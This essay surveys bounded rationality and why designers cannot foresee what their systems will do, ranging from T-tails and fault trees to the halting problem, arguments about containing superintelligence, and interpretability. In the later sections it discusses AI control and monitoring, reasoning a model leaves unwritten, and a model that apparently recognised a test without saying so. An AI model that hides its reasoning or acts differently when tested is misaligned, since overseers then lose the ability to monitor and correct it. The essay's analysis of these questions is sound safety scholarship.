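# Limits of human rationality in designing systems that stay under human control

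## Bounded rationality and what control asks of a designer

Bounded rationality is reasoning and choice by agents with limited information, time and computing power. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked on economics, psychology and early artificial intelligence, introduced the term in the 1950s. He wanted to replace the all-knowing decision-maker of economic theory with something closer to a real person. The idea applies to engineers as much as to shoppers or managers. The designers of an aircraft, a chemical plant or an AI system make many of the important choices before anyone has seen it run. Other people then have to keep it under control, and how well they manage depends partly on what the designers foresaw.

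### What a perfect choice would require

On most airliners, the horizontal tailplane is mounted low, on the fuselage. In a T-tail, it is mounted on top of the fin, where the air is usually smoother. This arrangement has benefits, but it also exposes the aircraft to a deep stall, in which the nose rises so far that the disturbed air behind the wing covers the tailplane. The elevator, which the pilot needs to bring the nose down again, then loses most of its force. *Towards a Theory for Unintended Consequences in Engineering Design* (Walsh, Dong and Tumer, 2019) uses the T-tail as an example of a design whose drawback designers know about and weigh against its benefits.

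A perfectly rational designer would need to know far more than that one drawback. The designer would need a list of every possible tail, including those nobody has drawn, and of every way the aircraft might behave with each one over decades of service, with pilots, repairs and weather the designer will never see. The designer would also need a probability for each outcome, a single scale for weighing fuel savings against a small chance of a crash, and enough time to compare everything before production starts.

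In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon stated this ideal formally. Each option *a* in a set A can lead to a subset S(*a*) of the possible outcomes S. Each outcome *s* has a value V(*s*) and, given the option, a probability P(*s* | *a*). The rational choice is the option with the highest expected value, the sum of V(*s*) × P(*s* | *a*) over everything in S(*a*). The arithmetic is easy once the inputs exist, but Simon objected that a person must already know the exact nature of every outcome to use the formula, so it cannot account for "unanticipated consequences." He also saw no evidence that people carry out such a calculation when facing a choice of any complexity.

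### Satisficing and the three bounds

Simon described a search for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, which he later called satisficing. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, examines options one after another and takes the first that meets it. Outcomes are rated only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the task is to find an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The aspiration level drops if the search keeps failing and rises if it succeeds easily.

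Herbert Simon gave the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A mathematician can improve on a fixed minimum price by calculating one for each day, working backward from the last. The lowest offer worth accepting today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing it and choosing optimally on every later day. But this requires knowing the probability of every possible offer on every future day. A seller without those figures starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

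The seller is limited by missing information. Chess players can see everything that matters, so their limit is computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an even purer example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person bets on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so a perfectly rational bettor would have to work it out, even if the work cost more than the prize.

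Time is the remaining bound. It overlaps with computation, since a faster machine does more in an hour, but faster machines do not shorten every wait. A designer with eighteen months until launch cannot observe how a new alloy ages over thirty years.

Engineers and managers cope with the limits of their rationality in ways that have their own drawbacks. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) pointed out that one can satisfice by finding either an optimal solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. He had taken the first approach in work on how a factory should smooth its production when demand fluctuates. If every cost follows a quadratic curve, the best rule is linear and needs only the average forecast of sales, with no other information about their probabilities. That rule is optimal for the factory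 in the equations but at best satisfactory for the real one. Likewise, a result that a designer proves about a simulation is at best satisfactory for the real system.

People also cope by replacing a broad goal with a smaller one they can measure, and by dividing the work among specialists. Simon first noticed how this affects judgment in the mid-1930s in Milwaukee, where two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the program's purpose but fought constantly over money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space that needed upkeep, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Neither had any measure of what another dollar would achieve in the other's half of the program. Two decades later, Simon and a colleague gave executives a written case about a company and asked them to identify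 its main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, and manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organization. An engineering firm divides its work in much the same way, so its departments will probably see different dangers in the same design.

Satisficing guarantees a satisfactory result if S(*a*), the set of outcomes that might follow, is complete. This condition is important for safety because a designer can check only the outcomes that somebody has thought of, so an option can pass every check and still lead to an outcome outside the set.

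### What human control requires

Human control of a system means that people can notice what it is doing, understand it, and change or stop it, all early enough to affect the outcome.

The T-tail shows how much of this a designer has to arrange beforehand. For the crew to notice an approaching stall, the aircraft needs a sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing, and a warning that a busy pilot will not miss. For the crew to understand the warning, they must have learned in training why a deep stall is worse than an ordinary one. Intervention is harder still, because a deep stall makes the elevator ineffective, and that is the control a pilot would use to recover. Many T-tailed aircraft therefore carry a device that pushes the control column forward before the wing stalls.

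Bounded rationality limits both the design team, which has months to work, and the operator, who may have only seconds to act. The designer has to work within the team's limits and also allow for the operator's. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines acting faster than people can understand them.

Simon's work on employment suggests a reason to leave some decisions to the operator. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, so the employer pays for the right to decide later rather than contracting for particular letters. That right is worth most when the future is uncertain. Human control has a similar value because a designer who cannot foresee a situation can leave the decision to someone who will be there when it arises. But this only helps if that person knows more by then and still has the means to act. The column-pushing device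 exists because somebody anticipated the deep stall. Against a danger that nobody anticipated, the crew has only whatever general provisions the designer made, such as spare time and controls that work in many circumstances.

### Unanticipated and unintended consequences

An unanticipated consequence is one the designer did not foresee, while an unintended consequence is one the designer did not aim at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a consequence can be both unintended and anticipated, like the known side effect of a medicine or the T-tail's tendency to deep stall.

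In his classic 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton described several causes of such consequences. According to Walsh and colleagues, these included lack of knowledge, honest error, and an ideology that blinds people to what their action does to some group. Merton also described willful ignorance, where someone goes ahead despite expecting a bad result. Walsh and colleagues argue that the consequences are then unintended but anticipated, which seems right. Merton added that results come from an action together with the conditions it meets, and that some unanticipated consequences are welcome. The demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, for example, turned out to be good for wildlife.

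Walsh and colleagues applied this to engineering. They define an unintended consequence as the difference between what a system does and what its makers meant it to do, and they stress that it can appear while everything is working normally. They contrast the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, where several safety mechanisms failed, with the internal combustion engine, which caused harm without any part breaking. The engine's designers knew that it gave off carbon dioxide but did not predict what the gas would do in the atmosphere. Their cases also include safety rules introduced after the *Titanic* sank, which required ships to carry more lifeboats. The extra weight made one ship, the *Eastland*, less stable and contributed to its capsizing.

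They propose sorting unintended consequences by whether the designers anticipated them. They trace the unanticipated ones to bounded rationality: designers lack knowledge of what a decision will lead to, can process only so much information, and run out of time and computing resources. Other consequences were anticipated but ignored, and the rest, like the deep stall, were anticipated and managed.

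The paper illustrates its theory with examples but does not test it. Its simulation of how false news on Facebook contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar uses invented numbers, and its predictions, such as that more novel designs will have more unintended consequences, still need evidence. The sorting is also harder to apply than it looks. Walsh and colleagues think Facebook's leaders probably did not predict how strongly misinformation on the platform would affect society, but they also cite reporting that the company knew of some of its problems earlier than it admitted and ignored warning signs. In a large organization, one office can have a warning that the decision-makers in another have never heard. Whether the result was unanticipated or ignored then depends on whose knowledge counts. The answer affects the remedy, because better forecasting does little for a company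 that already has the warning.

### When simple rules do better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for much of his career that the bounds on human rationality are not simply defects, and that more data and calculation do not always bring a designer closer to the right answer.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues in order of their past reliability, stops at the first that separates the cities (for example, only one has a team in the top soccer league) and ignores the rest. Researchers compared this rule with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many factors together, across 20 sets of real data, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has more dropouts. Regression fit the existing data more closely, but take-the-best predicted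 new cases better and used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Gigerenzer's group had expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate, and the decision theorists they asked had guessed it would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

The explanation is statistical. Prediction error splits into parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, across all possible samples. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. A flexible method has little bias, but when data are scarce it also fits the noise in its sample, which increases its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with an invented town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. Given 30 noisy readings, a quadratic curve predicted better than a tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the latter can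 match the true curve.

Google Flu Trends is a well-known practical case. It began with 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries, missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, and grew to about 160 variables. It then overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared the model over its whole run, from 2007 to 2015, with simply expecting each week's share of flu-related visits to equal the most recent official figure, a rule anyone can apply. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's model by 0.38. However, this comparison covers only one complex model, and a little more calculation did not reduce accuracy. With the official figures as first released, before corrections, a two-parameter regression on the same single data point had an error of 0.24, slightly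 better than the rule's 0.27.

Bounded rationality can still produce good decisions. When a designer has only a few past accidents to learn from, a generous safety margin may well protect people better than a detailed risk model fitted to those accidents. Gigerenzer holds that no rule is good or bad in itself, and that its success depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton built one artificial environment in which take-the-best did worse than a more laborious version of itself, and another in which it did better.

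How much harm bounded rationality does depends on the environment. The flu rule works where errors are small, a new official figure corrects them every week, and no single forecast has irreversible consequences. Even there, it cannot predict an outbreak before the outbreak shows up in the figures. The designer of a new kind of system has no figure from last week to rely on. Feedback may come very late, as it did with the combustion engine, or all at once in a crash. Good average performance is of little use when a single error cannot be undone, and calculating bias and variance does not help with an outcome nobody considered. Speed makes the problem worse, because operators have less chance to correct what the designer missed when a system acts faster than they can.

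Designers of complex systems are limited in several ways. They may know a design in full and still not work out its consequences, and their lists of hazards and goals are incomplete. Parts that are sound on their own interact in ways nobody considered. Tests cannot supply all the evidence needed for a decision, and a new technology has uses and abilities that nobody has yet discovered. Sometimes people fail to act on knowledge that already exists.

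## Why knowing how a machine is built does not tell you what it will do

The designer of a computer program, unlike a weather forecaster, has an exact and complete description of the thing they want to predict. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." If she was right, a designer who knows the orders should also know what the machine will do.

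### Consequences nobody has worked out

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered a variant of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him because he did too little calculation beforehand or did it in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, then forget he had assumed it by the time he ran the experiment. Turing thought people who believe such surprises are impossible wrongly assume that a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences, a fallacy to which he considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone. Savage's bettor, who knows what π is but not its remote digits, is a counterexample.

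Turing thought that anyone with a table of which state follows which could in principle predict everything a computer will do. Computers jump between distinct states, so a small error about their current state does not grow as it can in nature, where moving one electron slightly might decide whether an avalanche kills someone a year later. But the computer he used at Manchester had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to list in a table.

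Prediction is harder still for someone who sees only the machine's behavior. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. Turing himself could find any reply by running the program.

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, yet still able to predict its behavior to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he thought programmers try to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, and manage it only with a struggle. People can therefore know a good deal about how a machine behaves while knowing little about how it works, and the reverse is also possible.

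### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, Wiener (1960) resumed the argument in *Science* with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He especially objected to the reassuring conclusion that a machine made by humans must always remain open to human interference. Wiener argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limits, which makes them both effective and dangerous.

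Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have fit the wins best, and uses those weights in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were clearly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them.

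Wiener granted that people may sooner or later understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished its task, too late to prevent anything. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator can likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

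Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply he published in *Science* that September. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

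Samuel was right about where the behavior comes from. Every weight in his program followed from his rules and the games it had played, so a programmer cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine's will. But a theorem also follows from its axioms, and the person who wrote down the axioms may never have thought of it. Samuel needed a rule for finding good weights because he did not already know them. His reply therefore does not refute Wiener's main point, which was about what designers know and when they come to know it.

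Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain and saw no dangers in them beyond "our own stupidities and shortcomings." Samuel preferred this earlier view. He described the later Wiener as almost paranoid about automation and judged his fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. That was a fair verdict on the computers of 1981, but it is weak evidence about learning machines, because programmers had written most of the software of that time by hand.

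### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Deciding this is called the halting problem, and more time does not solve it, contrary to Wiener's assumption that enough time would bring understanding. Running a program settles the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year could stop the next day or never.

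Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or loop forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops." The checker gets this program wrong, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to a hypothetical program that verifies whether an AI model is safe. Its example is a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on itself, and gives an unacceptable output if the verifier has passed it.

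In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost anything a designer might want to know about a program's behavior. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists some questions that sound easy but fall under the theorem, such as whether a password checker accepts exactly one password.

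The proof shows that a general method for answering any such question would also solve the halting problem. For example, a pocket calculator's program has the property of adding numbers correctly, and a program that never answers lacks it. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program M stops on an input w. They write a new program, N, that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then adds the numbers it was given, as the calculator does. N adds correctly if M stops on w, and never answers if M doesn't stop. Anyone who could always tell whether a program adds correctly could therefore tell whether M stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. The same construction works for any other property of this kind. If a program that never answers has the property, the programmer replaces the calculator with a program that lacks it.

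### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They argue that no computation can guarantee its containment. The argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
2. To contain it, a control system must block R whenever R would harm people, and let it run otherwise.
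3. The control system therefore needs a procedure that takes any R and D, always finishes, and always says correctly whether harm will follow.
4. No such procedure exists. Take any program T with an input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem.
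5. A superintelligence and its world are complex enough for this to apply. R can simulate any program, D can include any program's input, and R's language contains an instruction that harms people.

The fourth step is sound, but the second and fifth require more than they seem to. The second defines containment as a control system stopping everything harmful and nothing harmless. A more cautious system could run only the programs it can prove harmless. It would reject some useful programs, perhaps most, but the halting problem does not rule out such a system.

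The fifth step has to extend the conclusion from all programs to the one program that somebody has built. It fails because a machine that can simulate any program need not act on what it simulates. R could run T on I, record that T stopped, and never execute the harmful instruction.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people sensibly use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence that learns and adapts. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a machine would be like, not on computability.

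### Choosing a program that can be checked

Rice's theorem is a problem for someone who must check an arbitrary program, but designers can choose to write a program whose behavior is easy to prove. Melo and colleagues therefore propose starting from a few components already proved to have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, even though no algorithm can pick out every such system from the set of all programs.

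Melo and colleagues give the example of a simple neural network, in which numbers pass through a fixed series of layers that multiply, add and apply a few other basic operations. Because the series is fixed and every operation finishes, the network always finishes. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them. Melo and colleagues also suggest a method that takes less computation: adding a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filtered system then passes this check on every input, whatever the network does.

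Both guarantees are narrow. Somebody has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main difficulty in practice. The halting problem also returns when a programmer runs the network in a loop, as AI agents do, feeding its outputs back in until it signals that it has finished. A limit on the number of rounds ensures that the loop ends, but checking each output separately does not establish that the combined effect of a thousand outputs is acceptable.

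Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this way around the problem. They argued that formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would use a language able to express any computation and would take the whole world as its input. Their point about language is weak, because a language limits what programmers can write but doesn't determine what they actually write. Their point about the world is much stronger, because a proof that a system is harmless needs a description of everything the system might affect. That description is short for a train timetable, but for a superintelligence it would have to cover the whole world.

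### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states, so if it runs without outside input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An observer with enough time and storage could record its states and find out which.

Checking every state a computer can be in does not help much in practice, because there are too many. Three hundred bits of memory can store only about 40 characters of text, but they allow 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A computer that had examined a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger computer, whose reliability would have to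 be checked by an even bigger one.

A machine with many states can also be easier to predict than it looks. A 300-bit counter that adds one at every tick passes through all 2³⁰⁰ states, yet anyone can predict what it will do next. Prediction becomes hard when a machine has no such pattern, or none that anyone has found, and this happens even with surprisingly small machines.

One example involves Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The busy beaver problem is to find which machine of a given size writes the most symbols before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 symbols behind. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote about it in 2016, nobody knew whether another machine of that size wrote more, because about 40 others seemed to run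 forever and nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024, in favor of the 1989 machine. People can answer such questions one at a time, but this one took 35 years, even though the full instructions for a five-state machine fit on one line.

### Programs that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) is the most recent attempt to turn these theorems into a limit on AI safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system, although the search may take impossibly long. The objection to Melo and colleagues is that an AGI would not stay fixed. It could rewrite itself into some other finite system, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible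 finite systems.

Gumbau Mezquita then treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks which programs' safety the rule leaves unchanged. Under certain conditions on the rule, keeping safety unchanged is a property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer the question for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

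This conclusion goes too far. Suppose a program prints a number and every night replaces itself with a version that prints the next number. It never stops changing, yet anyone can prove that it will only ever print a number. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but the conclusion is about each individual program. The containment argument has the same gap. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can escape the theorem by permitting only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this limits self-improvement, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

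A simpler result in the same paper is probably more useful to engineers. Checking takes time, so a system that keeps running after each change acts without a certificate during each check. Wiener similarly worried that understanding could come too late. A designer can make the system wait for the result, but then it loses some of the speed that made it attractive.

### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

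*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof that designers cannot predict even a particular system if it is smarter than they are. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

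Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, regularly chose moves its developers could not foresee. If they had been able to work out every move in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

However, the proof covers only people who predict every decision without help. A weak player can often guess a grandmaster's next move, for instance when there is only one sensible way to recapture a queen. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can usually run it to learn the original's move in advance, without getting any better at chess. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) marks the proof as not rigorous and puts a question mark beside its definition of "superhuman."

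A system's outcomes can be predictable even when its actions are not. An amateur playing a modern chess program cannot foresee its moves but can be almost certain of losing. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point, and cites physicists who found that some processes with no shortcut for predicting their details become predictable at a coarser scale. He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That does not follow, because safety depends on outcomes, and a designer can sometimes guarantee an outcome without predicting a single action. For example, a chess program that chooses only from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, and its programmer can prove this without knowing how any game will go.

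Predicting what a system will do is easier in chess than it usually is elsewhere, because the rules define winning completely and nothing on the board can hurt anyone. Outside chess, there are countless ways to reach a goal, and Yampolskiy points out that most of them have bad side effects. Even a confident prediction that a capable system will achieve its goal leaves open what else it will do along the way. A guarantee like the chess programmer's also requires someone to list the legal moves.

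### Reading a neural network

In 1950 Turing allowed that engineers might build a machine that works without being able to describe satisfactorily how it works, because their method was largely experimental. His description fits how companies now make AI models. Engineers design the layout of a neural network and a training procedure, which then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers improve. The largest models have trillions of these numbers. Developers can look up every one, and interpretability research tries to work out how the numbers together produce the model's answers.

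For years, the most ambitious aim of interpretability research was to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmar might recover readable source code from a finished program. One obstacle was that individual neurons, the network's basic units, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons to represent each concept separately, so nobody can tell what a network represents just by examining its neurons one at a time.

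In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting the early image model to flaws in its architecture, which weak research tools made look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret, whereas researchers had once found almost none that were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay's preliminary estimate that roughly 90 percent of the units examined in a large language model have one main function. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon.

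Readable neurons already have uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. It also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the training methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which someone who saw only the models' answers could easily have missed.

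Even if people could read every neuron, they would be in the position of a programmer who understands each line of a program, and they could still commit Turing's fallacy. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in a forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that the founders of interpretability hoped to anticipate harmful behavior before it appeared in use. To do that, people would still have to work out what billions of readable parts will do together in a new situation.

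Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had one of the teams most committed to the ambitious aim. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted much of its effort from this aim to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team made this change partly out of urgency. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

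*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for translating a language model's internal activity into text. Two copies of the model are trained together. One turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information in the snapshot.

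This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. When they used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model took its situation to be a test but did not say so.

A translation of this kind can show an overseer some of what is happening inside the model now, and human control depends on noticing such things in time. A designer still cannot use it to predict what the model will do next month. Lindsey writes that it becomes more urgent to improve and deploy monitors of internal activity as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

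## Why lists of hazards and goals are incomplete

A designer who could work out every consequence of a design would still have to decide which dangers to check for. Engineers list a system's hazards, the states that can lead to harm, before they choose protections, because nobody installs an alarm for a danger no one has thought of. The designers of a learning system similarly have to list what it should achieve, and the stated goal gives the system no reason to protect anything they left out.

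Experiments suggest that people are poor at judging how much is missing from a list. If they knew roughly how much was missing, they could keep searching or leave a larger safety margin, and incomplete lists would do less harm.

### A car that fails to start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Analysts use fault trees to estimate the risks of technologies too new to have a long accident record. One early tree, for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine, included volcanic activity, accidental drilling, a badly sealed shaft and a meteorite. If analysts forget a branch, they underestimate the risk.

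*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice missing branches, using the more familiar failure of a car that will not start. The full tree had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. The three psychologists showed this tree to 93 college students and gave two smaller groups trees that were each missing three branches. Everyone divided 100 delayed trips among the categories they could see. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

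Students who kept the missing causes in mind would have added those causes' share of failures to "all other problems." For example, students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0 percent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 percent to other problems. With those three branches removed, "other" should have risen to 46.8 percent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those for a group of professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

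| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | What "other" should have been | What "other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still visible. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent.

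Judged against the 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, mechanics who saw the shortened tree moved about 41 percent of what they should have moved to "other." Students with the same shortened tree moved only 16 percent, so Slovic and colleagues were a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

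The students' mistake was partly excusable, because the instructions called the branches on the chart "major deficiencies," and a student could reasonably conclude that anything left off was minor. The mechanics are harder to excuse, since they know how often ignitions fail. But a safety reviewer who receives a finished list from someone else is in much the same position as the students, and may trust it for the same reason. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole less likely.

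### What hazard reviews miss

Engineers usually search for hazards in teams and follow a procedure, which should help them miss fewer. The most widely used procedure in the chemical and oil industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant's drawings section by section, imagines deviations such as high pressure, and asks what could cause each one and what would follow.

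MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, compared HAZOP reviews of oil and gas facilities with a second method, which starts by imagining that each component fails. At a heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 distinct causes of trouble, while the second method found 93. At a natural gas well, the figures were 67 and 119. MacGregor promotes the second method, and a longer list is not always better. The HAZOP teams also identified hazards that the drawings could not show, such as a forest fire. But the team at the heavy oil facility never considered a familiar hazard, the loss of power.

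That team's list also became less complete, compared with the second method's, as the review went on. In the first two sections of the plant, the team listed about as many causes as were found with the second method. In the third section it listed 18, compared with 46 for the second method, and in the last it listed 2, compared with 10. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired, short of time or both. The gas well review showed no such decline, so this may not be typical, but the limits on time and attention that Simon described would make a list incomplete in this way.

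Such omissions contribute to accidents. MacGregor cites a study of 21 major incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people. The most frequent contributing factor was a hazard review that had failed to identify a credible cause. The study covered only serious accidents, so it does not show how often an ordinary review leaves something out.

### Estimating what everyone missed

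The overlap between two independent lists of hazards gives an estimate of how many hazards are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They tag and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is tagged.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 24 hazards are 60 percent of the total, which is therefore about 40. Together the teams listed 36 different hazards (30 + 24 − 18), so both missed about 4. In general:

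estimated total = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of hazards on the two lists, and N₁₂ is the number on both.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried this on a real project. The UK Ministry of Defence had hired two competing contractors to design the same equipment. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, had experienced analysts, and spent almost the same time on the early safety work for which records existed (344 and 350 hours). Safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the project phase and again at the end, and the second auditor did not see the first one's results.

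| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

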